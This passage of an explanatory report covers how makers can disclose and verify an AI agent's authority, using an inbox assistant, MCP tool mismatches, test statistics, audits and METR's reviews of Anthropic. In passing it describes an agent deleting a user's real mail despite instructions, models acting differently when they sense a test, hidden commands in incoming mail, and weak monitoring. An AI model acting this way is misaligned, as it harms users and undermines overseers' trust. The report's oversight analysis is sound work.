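Uncertainty about how far an agent will go can also stop people from using one that would help them. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some newcomers to agents hesitated to give instructions for this reason. The researchers called this "prompt gambling".

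An employer decides which company accounts an agent may use and has to answer to customers when something goes wrong. The employer needs the same information as the user, and must also know which instructions take priority when those from an administrator, an employee and an incoming email conflict. Changes to what the agent can do also matter more to an employer, since one update can allow a new action in hundreds of mailboxes.

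A third party, such as a client who receives the assistant's email, hasn't agreed to anything and can't see the settings. They need to know that AI wrote the message, whether a person approved it and how to reach that person. A client offered a discount will also want to know whether the offer is valid.

The six items below are a synthesis of these needs. No law or standard prescribes the list, and nobody has tested it on users. For someone with a Gmail account, the inbox assistant's maker could fill it in like this:

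| Item | Inbox assistant |
|---|---|
| Actions possible | Read all your mail and attachments, including password-reset codes. Write, change and discard drafts. Send mail to anyone from your address. Move any message to the trash. |
| Actions taken without approval | Everything except sending. If you turn off "Ask before sending", that too. |
| Enforced limits | While "Ask before sending" is on, our software blocks every message until you approve it. "Ask before deleting" is only an instruction to the AI, which may not follow it. |
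| Reversibility | You can't recall sent mail or recover an overwritten draft. You can restore trashed mail for 30 days. |
| Whose instructions prevail | Our built-in rules, then your employer's settings, then your requests. The AI has instructions to ignore commands in incoming mail, but our software doesn't enforce this. |
| Changes since the last version | Sending and trashing are new. The previous version could only read and draft. |

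The screen where people connect their account has room for one sentence, such as "This assistant can read all your mail, trash any of it without asking, and send mail after you approve it." People who receive the assistant's messages need a line in the message, such as "AI wrote this message and Dana Lee approved it" or "AI sent this message without review". If the assistant has no authority to make offers, that line could say so.

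Most makers would be embarrassed to admit that "ask before deleting" is only an instruction to the agent. They could avoid having to admit it by enforcing the limit, which would help users more than the disclosure does.

The list leaves out how well the assistant writes and how its maker tested it. Buyers should have that information too, but separately, because it doesn't describe the assistant's authority and could cause readers to miss the line about the trash.

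### Whether anyone would read it

Most people probably wouldn't read the whole table. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list during an installation. In an online survey, 3 percent correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

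People can still care how apps use their permissions. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used their permissions, then interviewed the owners. At least 80 percent would have blocked at least one request, and overall the owners wanted to block more than a third of all requests.

The timing and wording of a disclosure seem to matter. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013), Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh moved privacy information to the stage when people were still choosing an app, and rewrote it as a short "Privacy Facts" display. This helped participants choose apps that requested fewer permissions, both in a lab study with 20 people and in an online experiment with 366.

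All three studies are more than a decade old, and they concern phone apps, which mostly use permissions to collect data. An agent can also act, which may make people pay more attention to what it can do, but they may be just as keen to get through setup. The best guess from this evidence is that the one-sentence version belongs on the connection screen, before the user commits, with the full table one click away. The assistant could repeat the line about trashing just before it first trashes something.

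Asking for more approvals would be a poor substitute for disclosing an agent's authority. People who approve requests all day stop reading them, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of L4 agents.

A disclosure can also protect people who never read it. A company's administrator can read it on behalf of 500 employees, and a journalist can compare it with a rival's. A false statement in it would give the FTC an express claim to challenge. But readers can rely on a disclosure only if it is accurate, and a standard format doesn't ensure that. Apple's privacy labels for apps rely on what developers report, and Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post found in 2021 that many of the labels he checked were false.

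### Whether it would help attackers

The inbox assistant's disclosure would help an attacker write a malicious email, because it reveals that only instructions to the assistant protect the trash and guard against commands hidden in incoming mail.

But an attacker could learn nearly as much by subscribing to the assistant and experimenting on their own mailbox, which ordinary customers won't do. Keeping the weakness quiet would therefore hurt customers more than attackers. Staufer and colleagues faced a similar choice, since a public list of products with poor safety documentation could guide attackers to those products. They published the list, using only information that was already public, because they judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the risk.

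Some details should stay private. Users don't need the exact rules of a malicious-mail filter or a description of a flaw the maker hasn't fixed. A company that builds an agent for its own staff can tell outsiders what kinds of action the agent takes and keep the list of accounts internal.

### Whether authority changes too often to state

In some designs, an agent's authority can change without anyone updating the product, so nobody could keep a printed page up to date. In Shajari's example, a trading agent is limited to recommending trades after a severe market disruption makes its earlier tests irrelevant. Under *ARC*, a robot that stops meeting the conditions of its approval automatically drops a level.

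A maker could instead publish the most an agent can ever do and show its current authority on the settings screen. Shajari similarly distinguishes the *ceiling*, the most authority the person in charge has granted, from the *effective authority* that current evidence justifies, which can never exceed the ceiling. In a disclosure, the ceiling has to be what the credentials and software allow, since that may be more than anyone meant to grant. The inbox assistant's ceiling includes sending without approval, because the user can turn the approval setting off.

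Shajari also numbers each state of an agent's effective authority, and the number advances only when that authority changes. If the system approves an order under number 41 and the limits tighten before the order goes out, the number becomes 42 and the software rejects the order. A maker could put a similar number on its disclosure so that users could tell whether anything had changed since they last read it. Shajari has tested the scheme only on a trading prototype with a simulated broker, and has applied for patents on related ideas, but numbering a disclosure doesn't require the rest of the scheme to work.

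What an agent like OpenAI's dots can access depends on what each user connects. The software could use its record of those connections to generate a list of what the agent can access for each user, and update it whenever the user adds an account. An automatic list would still miss what tools can do in combination, such as resetting passwords with a mailbox and a browser. Someone at the company would have to identify those combinations and add them to the list.

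## How a stated authority level can be checked

When a company states how much authority its agent has, other people need a way to check its claims, and different claims need different evidence. The inbox assistant's maker states that the assistant can move mail to the trash, which a user can confirm from the account's permissions. The maker also states that its software blocks every message until the user approves it, but this depends on code that customers can't see. The maker admits that "ask before deleting" is only an instruction to the AI, and a buyer can learn how often the AI ignores it only by watching the assistant work.

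### Four kinds of check

| Method | What it can establish | Who can do it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | What the software can do, and whether a block covers every route | The maker or an auditor it lets in; anyone, if the code is public | The source code, and evidence that customers run that version |
| Inspecting granted permissions | The most the agent could do to an account | The user, an employer's administrator or the maker | The account's list of connected apps, or the credential |
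| Testing behavior | How often the agent does something under test conditions | Anyone with the product and a spare account | The version and settings that customers use |
| Reviewing logs of real use | What the agent did in the period the logs cover | The maker, or an employer for its own staff | Complete records, which may include private mail |

Only an assistant's code and permissions can show that it cannot do something, such as permanently delete mail. Ten thousand sessions without a permanent deletion wouldn't establish this. Tests and logs are better for disproving such a claim, since a single permanent deletion is enough.

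Checking permissions takes a few minutes, so it makes sense to do it first. But it may not show whether the inbox assistant can send email without approval, because an assistant that can only draft and one that sends freely may hold the same Google credential. The difference is in the maker's software, so an auditor would have to find every place where that software can call the mail server's send command and confirm that the approval step always comes first.

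Feng and colleagues accept reading an agent's code as a preliminary way to evaluate its autonomy, but point out that this doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. For example, a reviewer can't tell from the code whether an assistant will treat "clean up my inbox" as permission to trash 4,000 messages, because that depends on the model.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now get their tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To let agents use a mail service, for example, a developer writes a program called an MCP *server*. The server provides a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The agent's software, the *client*, passes this list to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client calls the tool, and the server runs the tool's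 code and returns the result.

The model never sees a tool's code, and MCP has no built-in way to check that the tool's description matches it. Anyone can publish an MCP server. If a careless developer described a tool as archiving messages when it actually trashed them, an inbox assistant using it would trash mail while the assistant's maker and user both believed it was archiving.

#### What counts as a mismatch

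Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often this sort of thing happens. They compare the functions *F* that a description claims with those in the code, and do the same for the effects *E* that a tool has on its surroundings. A tool is inconsistent if

*F*(claimed) ≠ *F*(actual), or *E*(actual) ⊄ *E*(claimed).

Any difference in function counts, in either direction. For effects, only the unlisted ones count, so a tool whose description warns of a change it never makes passes that half of the test. The definition leads to seven types of mismatch, illustrated here with an imaginary mail tool:

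| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | "Search mail and attachments" | Searches only mail |
| Undeclared function | "Search mail" | Also searches the user's cloud files |
| Misclaimed function | "Archive a message" | Trashes it |
| Ambiguous function | "Process mail" | Adds a label |
| Undeclared change | "Open a message" | Also turns on forwarding |
| Data leakage | "Summarize an attachment" | Also uploads it to another company |
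| Heavy use of resources | "Find a message" | First downloads the whole mailbox |

#### How the checker works

The researchers built DCIChecker, a program that analyzes source code without running it. It finds each tool and its description, then collects the function that implements the tool and the functions called from there, up to three levels down. It also lists sensitive operations, such as sending data over the internet.

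A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) then compares the description with the code. Models' answers tend to be swayed by how a question is worded, so DCIChecker uses one prompt that asks whether the description is consistent with the code and another that asks whether it is inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even just about the type of mismatch, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

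The researchers tested the checker on 400 real tools that they had labeled by hand. The first prompt alone caught only 47 percent of the inconsistent tools. The second caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. With the third prompt to settle disagreements, 96.00 percent of the flagged tools were inconsistent (the checker's *precision*), and the checker caught 97.46 percent of all the inconsistent tools (its *recall*).

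The recall figure is probably too high. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools, although it flagged only about one tool in nine overall. Of the 200 it had passed, 5 (2.5 percent) were inconsistent. If that rate holds for all 15,123 tools it passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,830, which would put its recall nearer 83 percent. Because the estimate of 380 is based on only 5 misses, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870.

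Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for DCIChecker. Researchers planted mismatches in 280 tools. DCIChecker caught 263 of them, while the best of four security scanners caught 69. A clean security scan is therefore weak evidence that a tool matches its description.

#### What it found

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, the most common language for them. It flagged 1,907 tools, a reported rate of 9.93 percent. But 2,170 of the tools had no description, and it flagged 11.20 percent of the 17,030 that had one. About a third of the servers had at least one flagged tool, and the 183 servers with three or more accounted for 60 percent of all flagged tools.

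These figures include mismatches other than hidden authority, so they aren't rates of hidden authority. The most common mismatch, at 35 percent of cases, was overclaiming, where a tool does less than described. Undeclared effects were the main problem in about a quarter of cases. That is roughly 470 tools, or under 3 percent of those with descriptions. Some of the tools with undeclared functions also belong in this group.

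A few cases are alarming. The developer of a tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange wrote that a confirmation prompt would require the user's explicit approval, but the code submits the order without one. Anyone building an agent on that tool might reasonably leave out their own approval step. Another tool is described as converting PDF files on the user's computer, but it uploads them to an outside service. Neither developer necessarily meant to deceive anyone.

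Researchers were comparing software with its description before MCP existed. In Android apps, they first compared the permissions requested with the ones the code used, and later looked for data collection that the written descriptions left out. Those descriptions were read by a person deciding whether to install the app, whereas a model using MCP reads a tool's description itself and may act on it immediately.

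#### Bad documentation and false descriptions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, looked at 10,831 MCP servers in several programming languages and found much higher numbers of problems. They sorted these into 18 categories, most of which have little to do with authority. Regrouping some of the larger and more relevant ones makes this clearer:

| Problem | Kind | Cases |
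|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool names | Poor documentation | 7,894 |
| No description of what the tool returns | Poor documentation | 3,093 |
| Irrelevant details | Poor documentation | 2,904 |
| Behavior that the description leaves out | Misstated function | 931 |
| Side effects that the description leaves out | Misstated function | 773 |
| Described behavior that doesn't exist | Misstated function | 572 |
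| Behavior inconsistent with the description | Misstated function | 72 |

Repeated names affect 73 percent of the servers and could lead a model to pick the wrong one of two tools called "read_file", but they don't make a tool look safer than it is. Another 3,449 cases, in which the description gives the wrong meaning for an input, are harder to classify. Many are probably harmless, but a mail tool that confused "older than 30 days" with "newer than 30 days" could trash the wrong emails. The labels came from GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date, so the counts are rough.

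Besides honesty, developers have a reason to care about descriptions because they affect which server a model chooses. When several servers did the same job, models chose the one with a description written to Wang and colleagues' standard 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Since the model can't check the code, a developer might gain some of that advantage by exaggerating.

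### How many clean tests are enough

Code and permissions don't show how often the assistant will ignore an instruction such as "ask before deleting", so somebody has to test it. A tester can ask it to tidy a mailbox several times and record whether it trashes anything without asking. If it never does, the tester still has to work out how confident to be that it will follow the instruction in future.

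If the assistant breaches the instruction with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the real breach rate were higher than this, a run of length *n* with no breaches would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

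| Clean tests | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches a year at that rate, for someone who makes 500 such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% (9.5% without the approximation) | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

The bound is a worst case that the tests haven't ruled out, and the real rate could be far lower. But 30 tests rule out very little, and even 3,000 may not be enough for a popular product. If 100,000 people each made one such request a day, a breach rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100 unapproved deletions daily. A single breach raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one breach in 300 tests leaves a rate of 1.6 percent possible.

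By contrast, if the maker removes the permission to trash mail, an auditor can confirm it from the credential and one attempted deletion.

#### Why real use may differ from tests

The formula only applies to situations like the ones tested. Three hundred runs on the same ten emails are weak evidence of how an agent will handle anyone else's mailbox. Summer Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks in a test inbox before it deleted her real mail. It may have lost the instruction because her real inbox was too large.

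Attackers are a bigger problem for estimating a breach rate. Someone who sends the assistant hidden instructions keeps trying different emails until one works, so those emails aren't a random sample. If a certain phrase gets past the model every time, a breach rate of one in 10,000 on ordinary mail no longer indicates the risk once that phrase is public. Testers can hire people to attack the product, but two weeks of failed attacks don't show how often later attackers will succeed.

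Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its evidence, noting that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A model might recognize a test mailbox by its invented colleagues and tidy threads. A copy of a real mailbox would be better, if its owner and the people who wrote to them don't object.

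### What logs add, and what they miss

Logs record real use, so they avoid most of these problems. The maker could compare the number of messages the assistant sent with the number of approvals it received, and look into any difference. Nobody has to read the mail, because the log only needs the time, the kind of action and the approval. An auditor should compare the maker's log with the mail server's own record, since a software fault that skipped the approval step might skip the logging too.

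A log search can miss things even when a company tries hard. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Inspecting the network connection beforehand could have caught the mistake.

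Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across these transcripts only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million with such signs. Claude found no other incidents as serious.

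These were mainly records of tests and training, not customers' conversations, but the same thing could happen with any log. The first search failed because it left out some of the relevant records, so reading the rest more carefully wouldn't have helped. The gap came to light only because an outsider might read the files.

### Autonomy certificates

A buyer can't do most of this work, so Feng and colleagues propose that a third party do it and issue an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. Other developers and agents could look up the certificate before dealing with the agent.

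The certificate's issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a written argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would then run private tests, so that the developer couldn't prepare the agent for them, and grant the certificate or send the case back for revision.

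Any change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database. Adding a web browser to the inbox assistant would require renewal, and so would moving it from personal mailboxes to a hospital's. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates.

The scheme still lacks an accepted way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails to reach a chosen success rate, it tries again with a person who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. Placing an agent at the bottom of their scale would take five rounds, although the tester could save time by starting at a guessed level.

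This test would suit the inbox assistant poorly because it measures how much help the assistant needs to succeed, while a mailbox owner worries about what it does without asking. An assistant that trashed 500 newsletters on its own would pass the first round with a perfect score and correctly get the highest autonomy level. But if none of the tasks involved deletion, the result wouldn't show whether the assistant had the power to delete. A certificate for a product like this would need to list permissions as well as a level, and an issuer could check the permissions directly.

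### Rechecking while the agent runs

A certificate describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. *Continuous authorization* means repeatedly checking whether the evidence still justifies what the agent is allowed to do. In the version described in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, evidence counts only while it is both valid and applicable. A test result is *valid* if it is genuine and hasn't expired or been withdrawn, and *applicable* if present conditions match those of the test.

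Suppose the inbox assistant was allowed to send routine replies by itself after passing 3,000 tests on English office mail. Its user then moves to Lisbon and starts getting mail in Portuguese. The tests don't cover this mail, even though they were sound and the assistant hasn't changed. Under continuous authorization, the software would go back to asking before each send, and could restore the old setting after someone had tested the assistant in Portuguese. With a certificate, the assistant would keep sending replies without asking until the developer noticed the problem and applied for renewal.

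The system also keeps a record of which permissions depend on which evidence, so it doesn't have to recheck everything after every change.

Continuous authorization would work only if something noticed when conditions changed. Software can easily detect a new language but might not recognize a new style of attack. Somebody also has to supply the evidence, so continuous authorization supplements tests and audits but doesn't replace them. In scripted scenarios, Shajari's trading prototype cut the agent's authority, restored it and rejected outdated approvals as intended, but the scenarios didn't include an attacker trying to bypass it.

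### What METR learned from unpublished material

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider with access can add. They deal with larger dangers than a deleted inbox, but the problem is still that a company is describing the limits on its own AI. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. It removed some passages before publication.

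Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. Unpublished examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

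A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That matters because a risk kept low only by models' limited abilities won't stay low as they become more capable.

This was a fairly light review, based on the internal report alone. METR has worked with Anthropic on quite different terms within a few months:

| Published | What METR had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
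|---|---|---|
| September 2026, on Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal risk report | Veto it or remove passages, though it removed none |
| November 2026, on AI speeding up AI research | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Remove non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

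In the November work, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. An outside reviewer can therefore dispute where a company places itself on its own scale, which is the main ability one would want in a certificate issuer.

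### Costs, secrets and independence

The checks vary widely in the time and money they take. The maker of a small product can look up the product's credentials in minutes and run something like DCIChecker for the price of a few model calls per tool. A thorough code audit takes specialists and time. Each test is cheap to run, but tightening the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. It would be reasonable to spend that money only on actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, and to rely on backups for the rest.

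Trade secrets are a harder problem. Competitors can learn almost nothing from a list of permissions, but they can learn a lot from code and logs. The usual compromise is to show the evidence to an auditor and publish the conclusion. For example, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what was missing, but readers have to take its judgment largely on trust.

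Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on opaque judgment like this. She also doubts that there is much for auditors to verify yet, because AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that somebody could clearly confirm or refute. That criticism is fair for claims about catastrophe, but claims about an agent's authority are easier to standardize. For example, an auditor could check whether the claim "Our software blocks every message until you approve it" is true, and publish the answer without revealing any code.

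Auditors depend on the companies they examine, even when unpaid. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one source of pressure. But it still needed Anthropic's permission to use the model before release, and a company that disliked a review could give it less access next time. If the auditor were a commercial certificate issuer, developers could also switch to a more lenient rival. Rules that let auditors publish without the company's consent would help, as would having a regulator or a group of customers choose the auditor. Failing that, auditors can at least disclose the terms of their agreement with the company, as METR does at the top of its reviews.

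Updates are probably the biggest practical obstacle, because a developer can change the code on an MCP server overnight without its users installing anything. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers maintain descriptions along with the code, and that marketplaces check MCP servers for mismatches before listing them. A small share of servers accounts for most of the mismatches, so a marketplace could make a lot of progress by starting with those.

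After each release, the maker of the inbox assistant only needs to repeat the checks that the release could affect. If the settings screen changes, the maker needs to check that the approval step still works. A new model can't change what the credential allows, but the maker needs to rerun the 3,000 tests. Adding a browser tool means repeating nearly every check, because the assistant could then reach accounts that no earlier check covered.
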